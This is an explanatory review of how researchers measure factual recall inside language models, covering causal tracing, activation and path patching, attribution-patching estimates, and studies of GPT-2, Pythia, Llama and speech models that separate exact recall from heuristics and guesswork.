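Meng and colleagues scrambled the subject with Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) instead of replacing it with another subject. This works for any prompt because it doesn't require a second subject with the same number of tokens. But a noised prompt has no correct answer of its own, so it doesn't provide a foil. The result also depends on how much noise the researcher adds. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still produce the right answer.

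Using the prompt pairs in PairedFacts, Zhang and Nanda compared corrupting the subject with noise to swapping in the other subject of the pair. After each corruption, they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with a swap. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swap, so a researcher who used only noise would have had much stronger evidence that these layers matter.

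Swapping sometimes gives sharper results than noise. When GPT-J did addition and subtraction, swapping the numbers concentrated the effect in particular layers up to four times as much as noise did. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use, though they don't claim that the results with noise are wrong.

Zhang and Nanda's evidence for this comes from the indirect object task. In GPT-2 small, a few "name mover" heads attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. After a swap, they behaved the same way with the two names' roles exchanged. After noise, they gave 0.26 to the correct name and 0.21 to the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored a group of earlier heads that steer the name movers. This recovered the full logit difference after a swap (a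 score of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). So noise seems to disrupt the mechanism as well as remove the information. They call this evidence tentative, and the task needs no stored facts.

Results also depend on which word is changed. When Zhang and Nanda changed the repeated name in the indirect object task, no combination of method and score found more than one of the three name movers. When they changed the two names in the first clause instead, most combinations found all three. They recommend swapping tokens where possible and trying different tokens. All of these experiments used denoising, on models with at most 6 billion parameters.

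### Probability or logit difference

Zhang and Nanda scored the factual experiments both by the probability of the correct answer, as Meng and colleagues had done, and by the logit difference. They added up the effects over all layers at the subject's last token and divided by the sum for its middle tokens:

| | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Subject swapped | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise on the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

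The last token of a swapped subject matters more than four times as much as the middle tokens when the effect is measured by probability, but only slightly more when it is measured by logit difference. If the subject is corrupted with noise instead of swapped, the last token matters less than the middle ones by logit difference. The claim that models process facts at the subject's last token therefore looks much stronger under probability than under logit difference.

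Probability exaggerates some effects because it is not linear in the logits. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. When they patched successively later layers of GPT-2 medium on a prompt about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, a modest rise in the logit difference around layer 17 showed up as a jump in probability. Accuracy has the same problem, but worse, since it changes only when the correct answer overtakes another.

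Measuring probability can also miss harmful components. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that make the correct name less likely. When Zhang and Nanda swapped names, the correct name's probability in the corrupted run averaged only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching one of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, short of the roughly 0.027 needed to count as detected, although the logit difference revealed the head. The same could easily happen with facts. "German" has almost no probability on the Gates prompt, which leaves little room for a component to reduce it.

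Both papers recommend the logit difference, but Nanda co-wrote both, so the recommendations are not independent. Heimersheim and Nanda still suggest calculating several measures, since this takes little extra compute once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most when the measures disagree.

### From components to connections

Suppose patching either an MLP layer at "Merkel" or a later attention head changes the answer. The MLP layer may act through that head or through some other head. Ordinary patching doesn't show which, because a changed activation affects everything after it. Path patching restricts the change to one connection.

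Wang and colleagues measure the effect of one component, the sender, on another, the receiver. In the simplest case, both are attention heads. They first record the activations on the clean and counterfactual prompts. They then run the clean prompt with the sender's output set to its counterfactual value and every other head held at its clean value, and save what the receiver would compute from these inputs. Finally, they run the clean prompt again with the saved value inserted at the receiver, let the later layers recompute, and measure the logit difference. Any drop is due to what the sender passes to the receiver without going through another head. To measure the sender's direct effect on the answer, they use the final vector as the receiver.

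Wang and colleagues recompute the MLP layers during the procedure, so a signal that passes through an MLP layer still counts as "direct". This may be harmless for the indirect object task. But an MLP layer may do the retrieving when a model recalls a fact, so a researcher studying facts would probably want to hold the MLP layers fixed too, or test them as senders and receivers.

Path patching can distinguish two cases that look the same under ordinary patching: component A affects the answer only through component B, or A affects the answer directly while B reads A's output and strengthens or weakens that effect. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with whole residual-stream vectors, then patching single components, and only then testing the connections between them. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalizes the technique into a way to state and test claims about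 which parts of a model produce a behavior.

However, the number of tests grows quickly. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 9,504 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Even without connections, exact patching needs a separate run for each component and each pair of prompts. With 144 heads and 100 pairs, that is 14,400 runs. *AtP* (2024) considers models with billions of parts to test, for which this is hopeless. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. Let $M(a)$ be the score as a function of one activation $a$, and let $\delta$ be the difference between that activation's values on the two prompts. The exact effect of the patch and its estimate are

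$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a) \qquad\qquad \hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate, given by the gradient $\nabla_a M$, as the activation moves to its new value. One backward pass gives the gradients for all activations, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every component on a pair of prompts.

The estimate fails when the score does not change at a steady rate, as can happen with attention. If a head gives the name "Merkel" a weight of 0.01 and a patch raises the underlying attention score by 4.6, the weight rises to about 0.5, but an estimate from the initial slope puts it below 0.06. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites *AtP* for the observation that attribution patching misses such saturated attention. Sharkey and colleagues listed the accuracy of the estimate as an open problem in 2025, and *Whose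 Effect Is It?* offers a partial answer.

Attribution patching can overestimate or underestimate effects. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact effects for connections between components and found that they correlated weakly (R² = 0.27), with the estimates about twice as large on average. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that the method underestimated one GPT-2 head's effect on the indirect object task by a factor of 4.4, ranking it 27th when exact patching ranked it 7th.

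Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and much less from the component itself. Their correction adds a term for how the gradient changes along the way:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{corrected}} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{T} H \delta$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. For large changes, they divide $\delta$ into several steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of exact effects, before and after a five-step correction:

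| Model | Facts, before | Facts, after | Indirect object, before | Indirect object, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 64.4 | 22.3 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6 | 32.1 | 14.8 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 40.7 | 16.5 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 48.7 | 19.8 | 3.5 |

The estimates were much worse for facts than in the indirect object task, and the correction helped much less. But the comparison is unfair because Zhang and Wang swapped names in the indirect object task, while in the factual prompts they replaced the third token with a random one from the vocabulary. The random tokens may explain part of the gap, since in a supplementary test that swapped one entity for another, the correction reduced the error by 54% on GPT-2 and 59% on Pythia-410M. The estimates are also better for ranking components than for measuring their effects. For facts in Gemma-2-2B, the rank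 correlation with exact patching was 0.72, which is high enough to shortlist components but not to decide which ones belong in a circuit.

A common alternative is to average the gradient over several points between the two prompts. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) gives the formula for this integrated-gradients variant, which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024. With $x$ and $x'$ as the inputs of the two prompts and $T$ as the number of points, its version for a single component is

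$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{IG}} = \delta \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \nabla_a M\!\left(x + \tfrac{i-0.5}{T}(x'-x)\right)$$

This catches some changes in slope that a single gradient misses, but it requires one backward pass per point. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* uses it because it is more accurate than the plain estimate. Zhang and Wang tested a related version that handles each head separately, and its errors on facts were almost the same as those of their own correction.

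Researchers can also measure a few effects exactly and use them to correct the estimates of the rest. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error on GPT-2. The errors were similar across sets of prompts, so exact measurements on some prompts could improve the estimates on others.

### Training a model to predict the result

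In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict the results of patching in words, with the aim of avoiding the intervention itself. For training data, they ran patching experiments on pairs of CounterFact prompts with the same relation and different subjects. The explaining model received the prompt, the position and layers of the patch, and the inserted vector, and had to predict whether the most likely answer would change and what it would be.

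The experiments were coarser than most described above. Li and colleagues patched blocks of eight or nine layers at once and inserted the same averaged vector in every layer of the block. Their prompts also listed possible answers, so a prompt about a capital city told the model to choose from a few countries or "unknown". The target models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were right on both points:

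| Explaining model | Predicting Qwen | Predicting Llama |
|---|---|---|
| The target model, trained | 64.0 | 48.6 |
| The target model, trained without the inserted vector | 59.9 | 45.2 |
| The other model, trained | 54.1 | 41.7 |
| The target model, untrained | 5.0 | 3.2 |

Each model predicted its own results better than the other model did, and Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own computations. But little of this advantage seems to come from reading the inserted activation, since Qwen predicted its own results better without it than Llama predicted them with it. One possible reason is that a model is better at predicting its own normal answer, which is the correct prediction whenever the patch changes nothing.

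The position of a patch also helps predict its effect. Li and colleagues sampled their data to limit such shortcuts, but some remained. In the training data for Llama, patching the subject's last token changed the answer in 1,101 of 1,203 cases in the first eight layers and 64 of 178 in the last eight. A model could therefore predict the effects fairly well by learning where patches tend to change the answer, without identifying what a particular activation contains.

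These predictions also give only the new top answer, not the logit difference, so they could not show whether a patch restores 0.7 of that difference or all of it. Li and colleagues see them as a fast complement to interventions and recommend checking them against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

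## What have these measurements found about how a single fact is recalled?

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers worked out roughly how a model such as GPT-2 XL completes a prompt like "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". The earliest layers gather the pieces of the name at its last token, where MLP layers add information the model associates with Merkel. Attention heads at "is" later draw on that information, while other components respond to "mother tongue" and raise the scores of languages in general. Researchers disagree about how the model gets from everything it associates with Merkel to "German", and nobody has fully explained how the MLP layers turn a name into facts.

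### The last token of the name

The evidence about the name's last token comes from Meng and colleagues, who used a form of denoising that they call causal tracing. They took 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, added random noise to the subject's tokens, and then restored clean activations to see how far the probability of the correct answer recovered. This probability averaged 27.0% on the clean prompts and 8.5% with noise, which they report as a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one residual-stream vector, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered an average of 8.7 points, nearly half of the total effect.

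The effect of the noise varies widely between prompts. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), the noise reduces the probability of "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in the city of" from 0.923 to 0.001.

The vector in layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers have written at that position. To find out which of those earlier outputs mattered, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, peaking around layer 17, while restoring attention layers recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where its effect peaked around layer 32.

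They then restored the vector at the subject's last token while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. Restoring it at the lowest layers no longer had an effect, but restoring it at higher layers kept most of its effect. They found no similar gap when they froze the attention outputs instead. This suggests that a clean vector in an early layer helps only if the MLP layers above it can process it, and that they have already done so by the time the vector reaches the higher layers.

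Meng and colleagues concluded from this that MLP layers in the middle of the model respond to the subject by outputting its stored properties, which attention then copies to the end of the prompt. They tested the idea by editing weights in these layers, although *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that edits elsewhere can change a fact as well. The emphasis on middle layers also depends on the method, since Zhang and Nanda later found that the peak almost disappears when researchers swap in another subject instead of adding noise.

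Causal tracing could only reveal components that carry information about the subject, because the noise left the words of the relation intact.

The important token sometimes comes before the last token of the name. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the effect was at "Mitsubishi", and for the maker of Windows Media Player, it was at "Windows". Each word is enough, or nearly enough, to identify the answer, which suggests that the model retrieves a fact as soon as it has read enough of the name.

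Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern in four other models, from GPT-2 Medium (334 million parameters) to GPT-NeoX (20 billion). But in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the very first layers also had a clear effect at the subject's last token. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) examined this in GPT-J by freezing the attention outputs and concluded that this early attention probably assembles the subject's name from its tokens and plays little part in retrieving facts about the subject.

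### From the name to the answer

Causal tracing finds the positions where information about the subject matters, but it doesn't follow that information to the answer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues followed the information to the answer by cutting connections in the model. For each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model answered correctly.

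Their method, attention knockout, stops one position from drawing on another. An attention head computes its weights as

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M\right)$$

where the first term contains the head's raw scores for every pair of positions and $M$ is normally used to hide later positions. Setting $M_{rc} = -\infty$ makes the weight that position $r$ gives to position $c$ exactly zero. The head's other weights grow so that they still add up to one. Geva and colleagues did this for all heads in a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and measured the change in the probability of the model's answer.

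The probability fell by up to 60% when the last position could not draw on the subject in the middle to upper layers. It fell by 35% to 45% when the last position could not draw on the rest of the prompt, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject. This order held whether the prompt mentioned the subject or the relation first.

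This comparison has no second subject and no foil. It shows where information moves directly to the last position. But a small effect at some layer would not prove that nothing important moves at that layer, since the information might already have travelled through another position. Geva and colleagues block several layers at once to reduce this problem.

To see what the vector at the subject's last token contains, they also converted it into scores for every token in the vocabulary, as if it were the model's final vector, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". They counted how many of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share was close to 50% in the upper layers. For the average of the subject's token vectors before the first layer, it was 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5%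 in GPT-J.

Geva and colleagues call this process subject enrichment. In GPT-2 XL, setting the outputs of early MLP layers to zero, ten layers at a time, reduced the share of related words by about 88%. Doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. This supports the role Meng and colleagues gave to MLP layers, but places much of it in earlier layers. The measure is rough, because a word that appears in an article about Iron Man isn't necessarily a fact about him, and the conversion into words is only approximate before the final layer.

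The model must then get one attribute out of the enriched vector. In 68.2% of the prompts, the model's eventual answer ranked first when the output of at least one attention layer at the last position was converted into words in the same way. The same was true of at least one MLP layer in 31.3% of prompts. Just before attention extracted the answer, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention does more than pass on the strongest word. When the last position was blocked from attending to the subject, attention extracted the answer in only 30.2% of prompts. Blocking the other words in the prompt instead had about the same effect (31.5%).

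Their account therefore has three stages:

1. Early MLP layers enrich the vector at the subject's last token.
2. Information about the relation moves to the last position.
3. Attention heads at the last position use the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject.

The experiments support the third stage less well than the other two. They show that the model needs both the subject and the relation, but this would also be true if some heads raised the scores of words connected with Merkel, others raised the scores of languages, and the model added the results. Geva and colleagues measured whole attention layers, which add up the outputs of their heads, so their figures fit either explanation.

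Models may store some facts in their attention heads as well as in their MLP layers. In the cases where attention extracted the answer, the weights of at least one head already linked one of the subject's tokens to that answer 30.2% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% of the time in GPT-J.

### Athletes and their sports

To see how the lookup works in detail, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), in *Fact Finding*, studied only one relation, which sport an athlete plays. They used the language model Pythia 2.8B and 1,500 athletes who play one of three sports, baseball, basketball or American football. They kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Each prompt began with a worked example about a golfer, which showed the model what kind of answer to give without favouring any of the three sports.

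People's names suited the project because a first name or surname alone usually doesn't identify the person. Many people are called Michael and many are called Jordan, so the model has to combine the two names before it can retrieve "basketball".

For each athlete, the counterfactual prompt named a random athlete from another sport. The team replaced a component's direct contribution to the final scores with its contribution on the counterfactual prompt, and measured how much the logit difference between the two sports changed. Only a few components had much effect. The most important was head 20 in layer 16, which mostly draws on the last token of the name. It contributes directly to the answer and also writes to the last token of the name, where several other important heads read that output.

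A component that raises all three sports equally cancels out in this comparison. The team suspected that the golf example affects exactly such components.

They then simplified the model step by step, checking after each step how often it still gave the right sport:

- They replaced everything from layer 16 onwards at the last name token with a fixed linear formula, which they calculated from the weights of the important head and the weight vectors of the three answers. Accuracy fell from 100%, which the selection of athletes guaranteed, to 98%.
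- They applied the same formula to earlier layers. By layer 6, it already gave the right sport for about 90% of the athletes.
- They ran the model on the names alone, without the example or the question. The formula still worked, with a small loss of accuracy, so the model seems to retrieve an athlete's sport whether or not anyone asks for it.
- They replaced the outputs of all attention heads from layer 2 onwards with averages (the first layer is layer 0). This also made little difference to the lookup.

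The first two layers therefore gather the parts of the name at its last token, and the MLP layers above them look up the sport. With the simplifications combined, MLP layers 2 to 6 were enough for 85% accuracy, and including more layers raised it to 94%. Random guessing among the three sports would be right about a third of the time. The team chose layer 6 as the endpoint for convenience and notes that almost any endpoint between layers 4 and 15 would have worked.

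This result is much narrower than the claim that MLP layers store facts, and it is better supported because the simplified model still performs the task. The team had wanted to explain how the neurons in those five layers turn a name into a sport, but mostly failed. They ruled out some simple explanations without finding a complete one.

They had expected superposition to be a difficulty from the start. Models seem to store facts in superposition, representing more features than they have neurons, so each neuron helps store many unrelated facts. Researchers therefore learn little about what a neuron does for any one athlete by looking at what activates it.

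After the attempt failed, the team came to think that the task was part of the problem. A model can add two numbers by following a rule, and its intermediate steps may correspond to parts of that rule, such as carrying a digit. No rule connects the name "Michael Jordan" with basketball, so the model has to memorise the pair. The steps between the name and the sport may then be arbitrary combinations of details about particular names, with no meaning a person could state. If so, we could know exactly where a lookup happens, and even copy it, without finding a description of how it works that is shorter than the list of facts.

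How language models store facts is still unclear, according to Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*. They study MLP layers they built to store chosen facts, rather than the layers of a trained model. This can show one way MLP layers could store facts, but a trained model may do it differently.

### Adding up partial answers

Chughtai and colleagues studied the same model as the Google DeepMind team but asked how it combines the subject with the relation. They used 106 handwritten prompts with ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and included a prompt if the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions. They used direct logit attribution, but split each attention head's contribution into the part from the subject's words and the part from the relation's words. They also compared many alternative answers, both other facts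 about the subject and other answers to the same relation.

They found four mechanisms that contribute to the answer at the last position:

- **Subject heads** draw on the subject and raise words connected with it. They do so even when the prompt asks for something else, so one of them raises "basketball" when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country.
- **Relation heads** draw on the relation and raise many possible answers to it, such as a whole range of countries. They mostly ignore the subject.
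- **Mixed heads** draw on both.
- **MLP layers** at the last position raise many answers of the right kind, without favouring the correct one.

The model adds these contributions together. Similarly, in the invented example earlier in this report, components A and B put "German" ahead of both "English" and "Berlin" only when combined.

A mixed head in layer 22 is a real example. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the relation's words contribute 1.082 to "games" and 1.026 to "basketball", so they slightly favour the wrong word. The subject's words contribute 0.397 to "basketball" and less to "games". The head's totals are 1.427 for "basketball" and 1.354 for "games". The right word's lead is small, and the model relies on similar contributions from many other components.

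The model also ranks highly some wrong answers that fit only one half of the prompt, as we would expect if it adds up partial answers. When asked which country the Eiffel Tower is in, it ranks "France" first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third. "Belgium" is a country unrelated to the tower, and "Paris" is the city where it stands.

This account of the final stage differs from that of Geva and colleagues, in which the relation determines what attention extracts from the subject. Chughtai and colleagues looked for heads whose attention to the subject depends on the relation in an understandable way, but found only a handful, all related to countries. Both accounts can be partly true, and the balance probably differs between models.

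Across all prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit (measured relative to the average logit), relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These figures leave out several components that lower the answer's logit. The boundaries between the types of head are somewhat arbitrary. Chughtai and colleagues call a head a subject head if the subject's words supply more than ten times as much of its contribution as the relation's words, and a relation head if the reverse holds.

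They also removed each mechanism's direct contribution to the scores and measured how much the loss rose. The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, so a higher loss means a less probable answer. They left indirect effects alone because other components can compensate for a missing one. The table gives the increase for three of the relations:

| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP layers |
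|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| Country of a landmark | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| Capital city | 67% | 206% | 91% | 223% |

All four mechanisms matter, but their importance depends on the relation and the score. The loss compares the correct answer with every other token, so it rises steeply when the model no longer assigns high probability to sports. If the score had been the logit difference between basketball and baseball, the MLP layers at the last position would have had very little effect on it, because they raise both logits.

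That explains why the two studies of Pythia 2.8B describe such different circuits for the same relation. The Google DeepMind team always compared one sport with another, so their circuit consists of the parts that depend on the athlete. The studies agree where they overlap. The team's most important head, which is in layer 16, and its second most important head are both among the main subject heads for sports in *Summing Up The Facts*. However, Nanda worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

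The roles of different heads also seem less distinct in larger models. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, Chughtai and colleagues found a relation head that favoured the correct sport even though it drew only on the relation's words. When they stopped those words from drawing on the subject, the head favoured the same sports for every athlete. So in this model, information about the athlete had already reached the words "plays the sport of" before the head drew on them.

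### Circuits for whole relations

The studies so far picked out components by type or position. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, instead let an algorithm search for a complete circuit for each relation. They represented GPT-2 Medium as a graph of attention heads, MLP layers, the input and the output. The algorithm goes through the edges between them one by one, sets each to zero, and calculates how much the logarithm of the correct answer's probability falls:

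$$S(e) = \log p(\text{answer}) - \log p_{\text{without } e}(\text{answer})$$

If the fall is smaller than a threshold, such as 0.01, the algorithm permanently deletes the edge. The edges left at the end are the circuit. A search takes one to two days for each kind of knowledge.

Because this method uses neither a counterfactual prompt nor a foil, it can keep edges that respond to the relation, which a comparison between Merkel and Gates would cancel. But it can also keep edges that the model needs for any prompt, since setting an edge to zero removes everything it carries. The method tests edges one at a time, so it may discard one of two alternative paths to the same answer.

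The circuits had between 102 and 573 edges for most of the 14 kinds of knowledge, and only 92 for a person's native language. Yao and colleagues report that less than 10% of the original graph keeps over 70% of its performance. They count an answer as correct if it is among the model's top ten tokens. The table gives the share of correct answers for some of the relations:

| Relation | Edges | Circuit, facts used in the search | Full model, new facts | Circuit, new facts |
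|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's native language | 92 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Country's language | 329 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Landmark's country | 278 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Capital city | 451 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 433 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Average of all 14 | | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The 70% figure comes from the facts used in the search, on which the full model scored 0.98 on average. On new facts, the circuits did slightly better than the full model on average, but results varied widely between circuits. The circuit for fruit lost most of the model's ability, while the one for countries' languages correctly answered many questions that the full model got wrong. Random circuits of the same size scored zero throughout, so the search does find something relevant.

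Yao and colleagues suggest that other components add noise, which the circuit lacks. Alternatively, the score may be too lenient. A circuit that ranked the ten most common languages highest for everybody would often have the right one in its top ten without using the person's name. For a relation such as native language, we can't tell from this score whether the circuit retrieves facts about people or mainly recognises that the prompt asks for a language.

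The roles of individual heads inside the circuits are more informative. Yao and colleagues describe "mover" heads, which bring information from the subject to the last position, and relation heads like those of Chughtai and colleagues. When they removed a mover head, the model gave higher probabilities to "Italian", "English" and "Spanish", so it still produced a language, but the wrong one. When they removed a relation head, words such as "a" and "that" became more likely. This matches the split between subject and relation that Chughtai and colleagues found, although the two studies used different methods and models.

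The timing of recall differs between models. In GPT-2 Medium, given the prompt "The official language of France is", "French" rises gradually in rank at the last position through the early and middle layers, and comes first after MLP layer 17. Yao and colleagues contrast this with the later extraction that Geva and colleagues describe. In TinyLLaMA, a small model with a newer design, the correct answer rises sharply within a few layers, and recall involves fewer heads with a recognisable function.

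### Newer models and spoken prompts

More recent work supports the view that the subject's last token is important, but does not always find that MLP layers contribute most there. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) repeated the comparison across several families of models. In models based on Qwen, early attention layers contributed more at that token than MLP layers did, the reverse of the result for GPT-2 XL. Freezing outputs, as Meng and colleagues had done, did not suppress the influence of attention enough for this comparison, so the study also blocked each module's output directly.

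The study takes this as evidence that early attention layers help to store facts in these models, but the result has another possible explanation. In Pythia 2.8B, the first two layers use attention to combine the parts of a name, and MLP layers then look up the fact. If Qwen works in the same way, blocking early attention would leave the MLP layers with "Merkel" but no "Angela", and recall would suffer even if attention stored nothing about her. Blocking a module shows that recall needs its output, but that output could be the combined name or the fact itself. The Google DeepMind team's test for athletes, which checked layer by layer whether the answer was already readable, would help to determine which it is.

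Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, tested whether a model recalls facts in the same way when the prompt is spoken as when it is written. They used SpiritLM, a version of the text model Llama 2 trained further on a mixture of text and speech. SpiritLM turns a recording into speech tokens and processes them with the same layers it uses for text.

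They started from the factual prompts of Meng and colleagues and created spoken versions with a speech synthesiser. To check the recordings, they had another program transcribe them. It got 19% of the words wrong, partly because names are hard to transcribe. They kept prompts that SpiritLM could answer and repeated causal tracing with text and with speech, with the model answering in text in both cases. For speech, they first had to find which part of the recording contained the subject so that they could add noise to the right tokens.

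With written prompts, SpiritLM behaved almost exactly like the original text model. Both showed the basic pattern found in 2022, with strong effects at the subject in MLP layers and at the last position in higher layers. The pattern therefore holds in a newer family of models, and after further training on speech. With spoken prompts, the effects were much weaker and more spread out, although some effect remained around the subject.

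Modica and colleagues conclude that the mechanism carries over only partly. They suspect that the model represents speech and text differently enough to interfere with recall, but they can't rule out that the weaker effects come from experimental noise or errors in matching speech tokens to words. The effects may also be weaker because a spoken name takes up many more tokens than a written one, so each restored token may contain only a small piece of it. The effects could then be small at every position even if the model retrieves the fact in the same layers. Restoring all the tokens of the spoken name together would be a fairer comparison with restoring the last token of a written one.

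## Was the answer recalled, guessed or copied from the prompt?

Studies of factual recall mostly use prompts that the model completes correctly, and assume that it recalled the answer. But a model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" without storing anything about her, because her name sounds Swedish. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that accuracy alone can't identify recall. The answer "German" to a prompt about Angela Merkel could also be a guess from her name.

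### Four kinds of prediction

Saynova and colleagues distinguish four ways in which a model can arrive at its next word:

- **Exact fact recall:** the model has memorised the fact and retrieves it.
- **Heuristics recall:** the model follows a shortcut, for example that people with Korean-sounding names tend to live in Korea.
- **Guesswork:** the model gives a word of the right kind, such as a city, but has no stable preference for it.
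- **Generic language modelling:** the text doesn't ask for a fact at all, as when the model continues "Benjamin later joined a number of other" with "clubs".

Researchers sort predictions mainly by changing the prompt and checking whether the model still makes the same prediction. In the first test, which rewords the prompt, a prediction counts as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases, and as a guess if it appears there for only one. For example, GPT-2 XL predicted "Russia" as the origin of the Berlin record label Sonar Kollektiv under only one wording.

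Three more tests check for shortcuts. The first replaces the subject with a pronoun or a general noun. If "Japan" is already among the model's top ten continuations of "It is the capital city of", then its prediction of "Japan" after "Tokyo is the capital city of" may not depend on "Tokyo". The second prompts the model for the country or city where the subject's name is common, and flags the original prediction if it is among the top ten answers. The third checks whether the subject and the answer overlap in spelling.

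To count as exact recall, a prediction must be correct, confident and free of these shortcuts. The subject's Wikipedia page must also have had more than 1,000 views in 2019, by the study's measure, which makes it likely that the model has memorised the fact. For the examples of heuristics, Saynova and colleagues invented the subjects so that no model could have memorised facts about them. GPT-2 XL confidently predicted that one of them, "Serok Nuvrome", was a citizen of Ukraine.

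The shortcut tests can miss guesses and discard real recall. GPT-2 XL linked the invented "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer, and none of the tests flagged it. The name test can make the opposite mistake. If a model outputs that "Angela Merkel" is a common name in Germany, it may be using information it has stored about her. Discarding such cases does little harm when collecting clear examples, but it makes any count of shortcuts less certain. Among 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, Saynova and colleagues found 510 that the model probably completes using heuristics and 365 about subjects too obscure for it to have memorised. Even if 510 is somewhat too high, a large part of this widely used set is doubtful evidence of recall.

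### Each kind gives a different trace

Saynova and colleagues then ran causal tracing on 1,000 prompts of each kind. This method scrambles the subject with noise and then restores clean activations. They divided each recovered probability by the amount the noise had removed, because the model assigns some answers far more probability than others.

Meng and colleagues had reported a clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. In GPT-2 XL, only exact recall produced this peak. For guesses and generic text, late layers at the last position of the prompt mattered most, and for heuristics no position stood out. The same conclusions held for two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

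They also repeated the experiment in which Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from drawing on other parts of the prompt. The table gives the approximate fall in the prediction's probability in GPT-2 XL:

| Kind of prediction | Subject blocked | Rest of the prompt blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | 80% | 15–45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics recall | little or none | at most 20% |
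| Generic language modelling | 7% | 50% |

Geva and colleagues found a fall of up to 60% for the subject, which is between the falls for exact recall and guesswork. Saynova and colleagues suspect that Geva and colleagues averaged over both.

The surprising result for heuristics may arise because the category combines two kinds of answer. When the sound of a name suggests the answer, information about the name has to reach the last position, so blocking the name should matter. But the category also includes answers that come from the wording alone, such as "Canada" for the citizenship of the invented Balo Windhair, and these don't need the name. Saynova and colleagues therefore also analyse the two kinds separately.

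The four kinds of example differ in more than mechanism. The exact-recall examples are all correct and concern well-known subjects, while many of the guesses are wrong and the heuristic examples use invented people. Saynova and colleagues also found that their results changed with the probability of the prediction, even within one category, so some of the differences between categories may reflect how confident the model is. Still, a small classifier could tell the four kinds apart from their causal tracing results with 72% to 78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance.

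### What an average can hide

Saynova and colleagues also tested a mix of 330 cases of exact recall, 340 of heuristics and 330 of guesswork. The average again showed a clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. This average alone would suggest that these layers are decisive for factual prompts in general, although 67% of the sample came from categories that don't show the peak by themselves.

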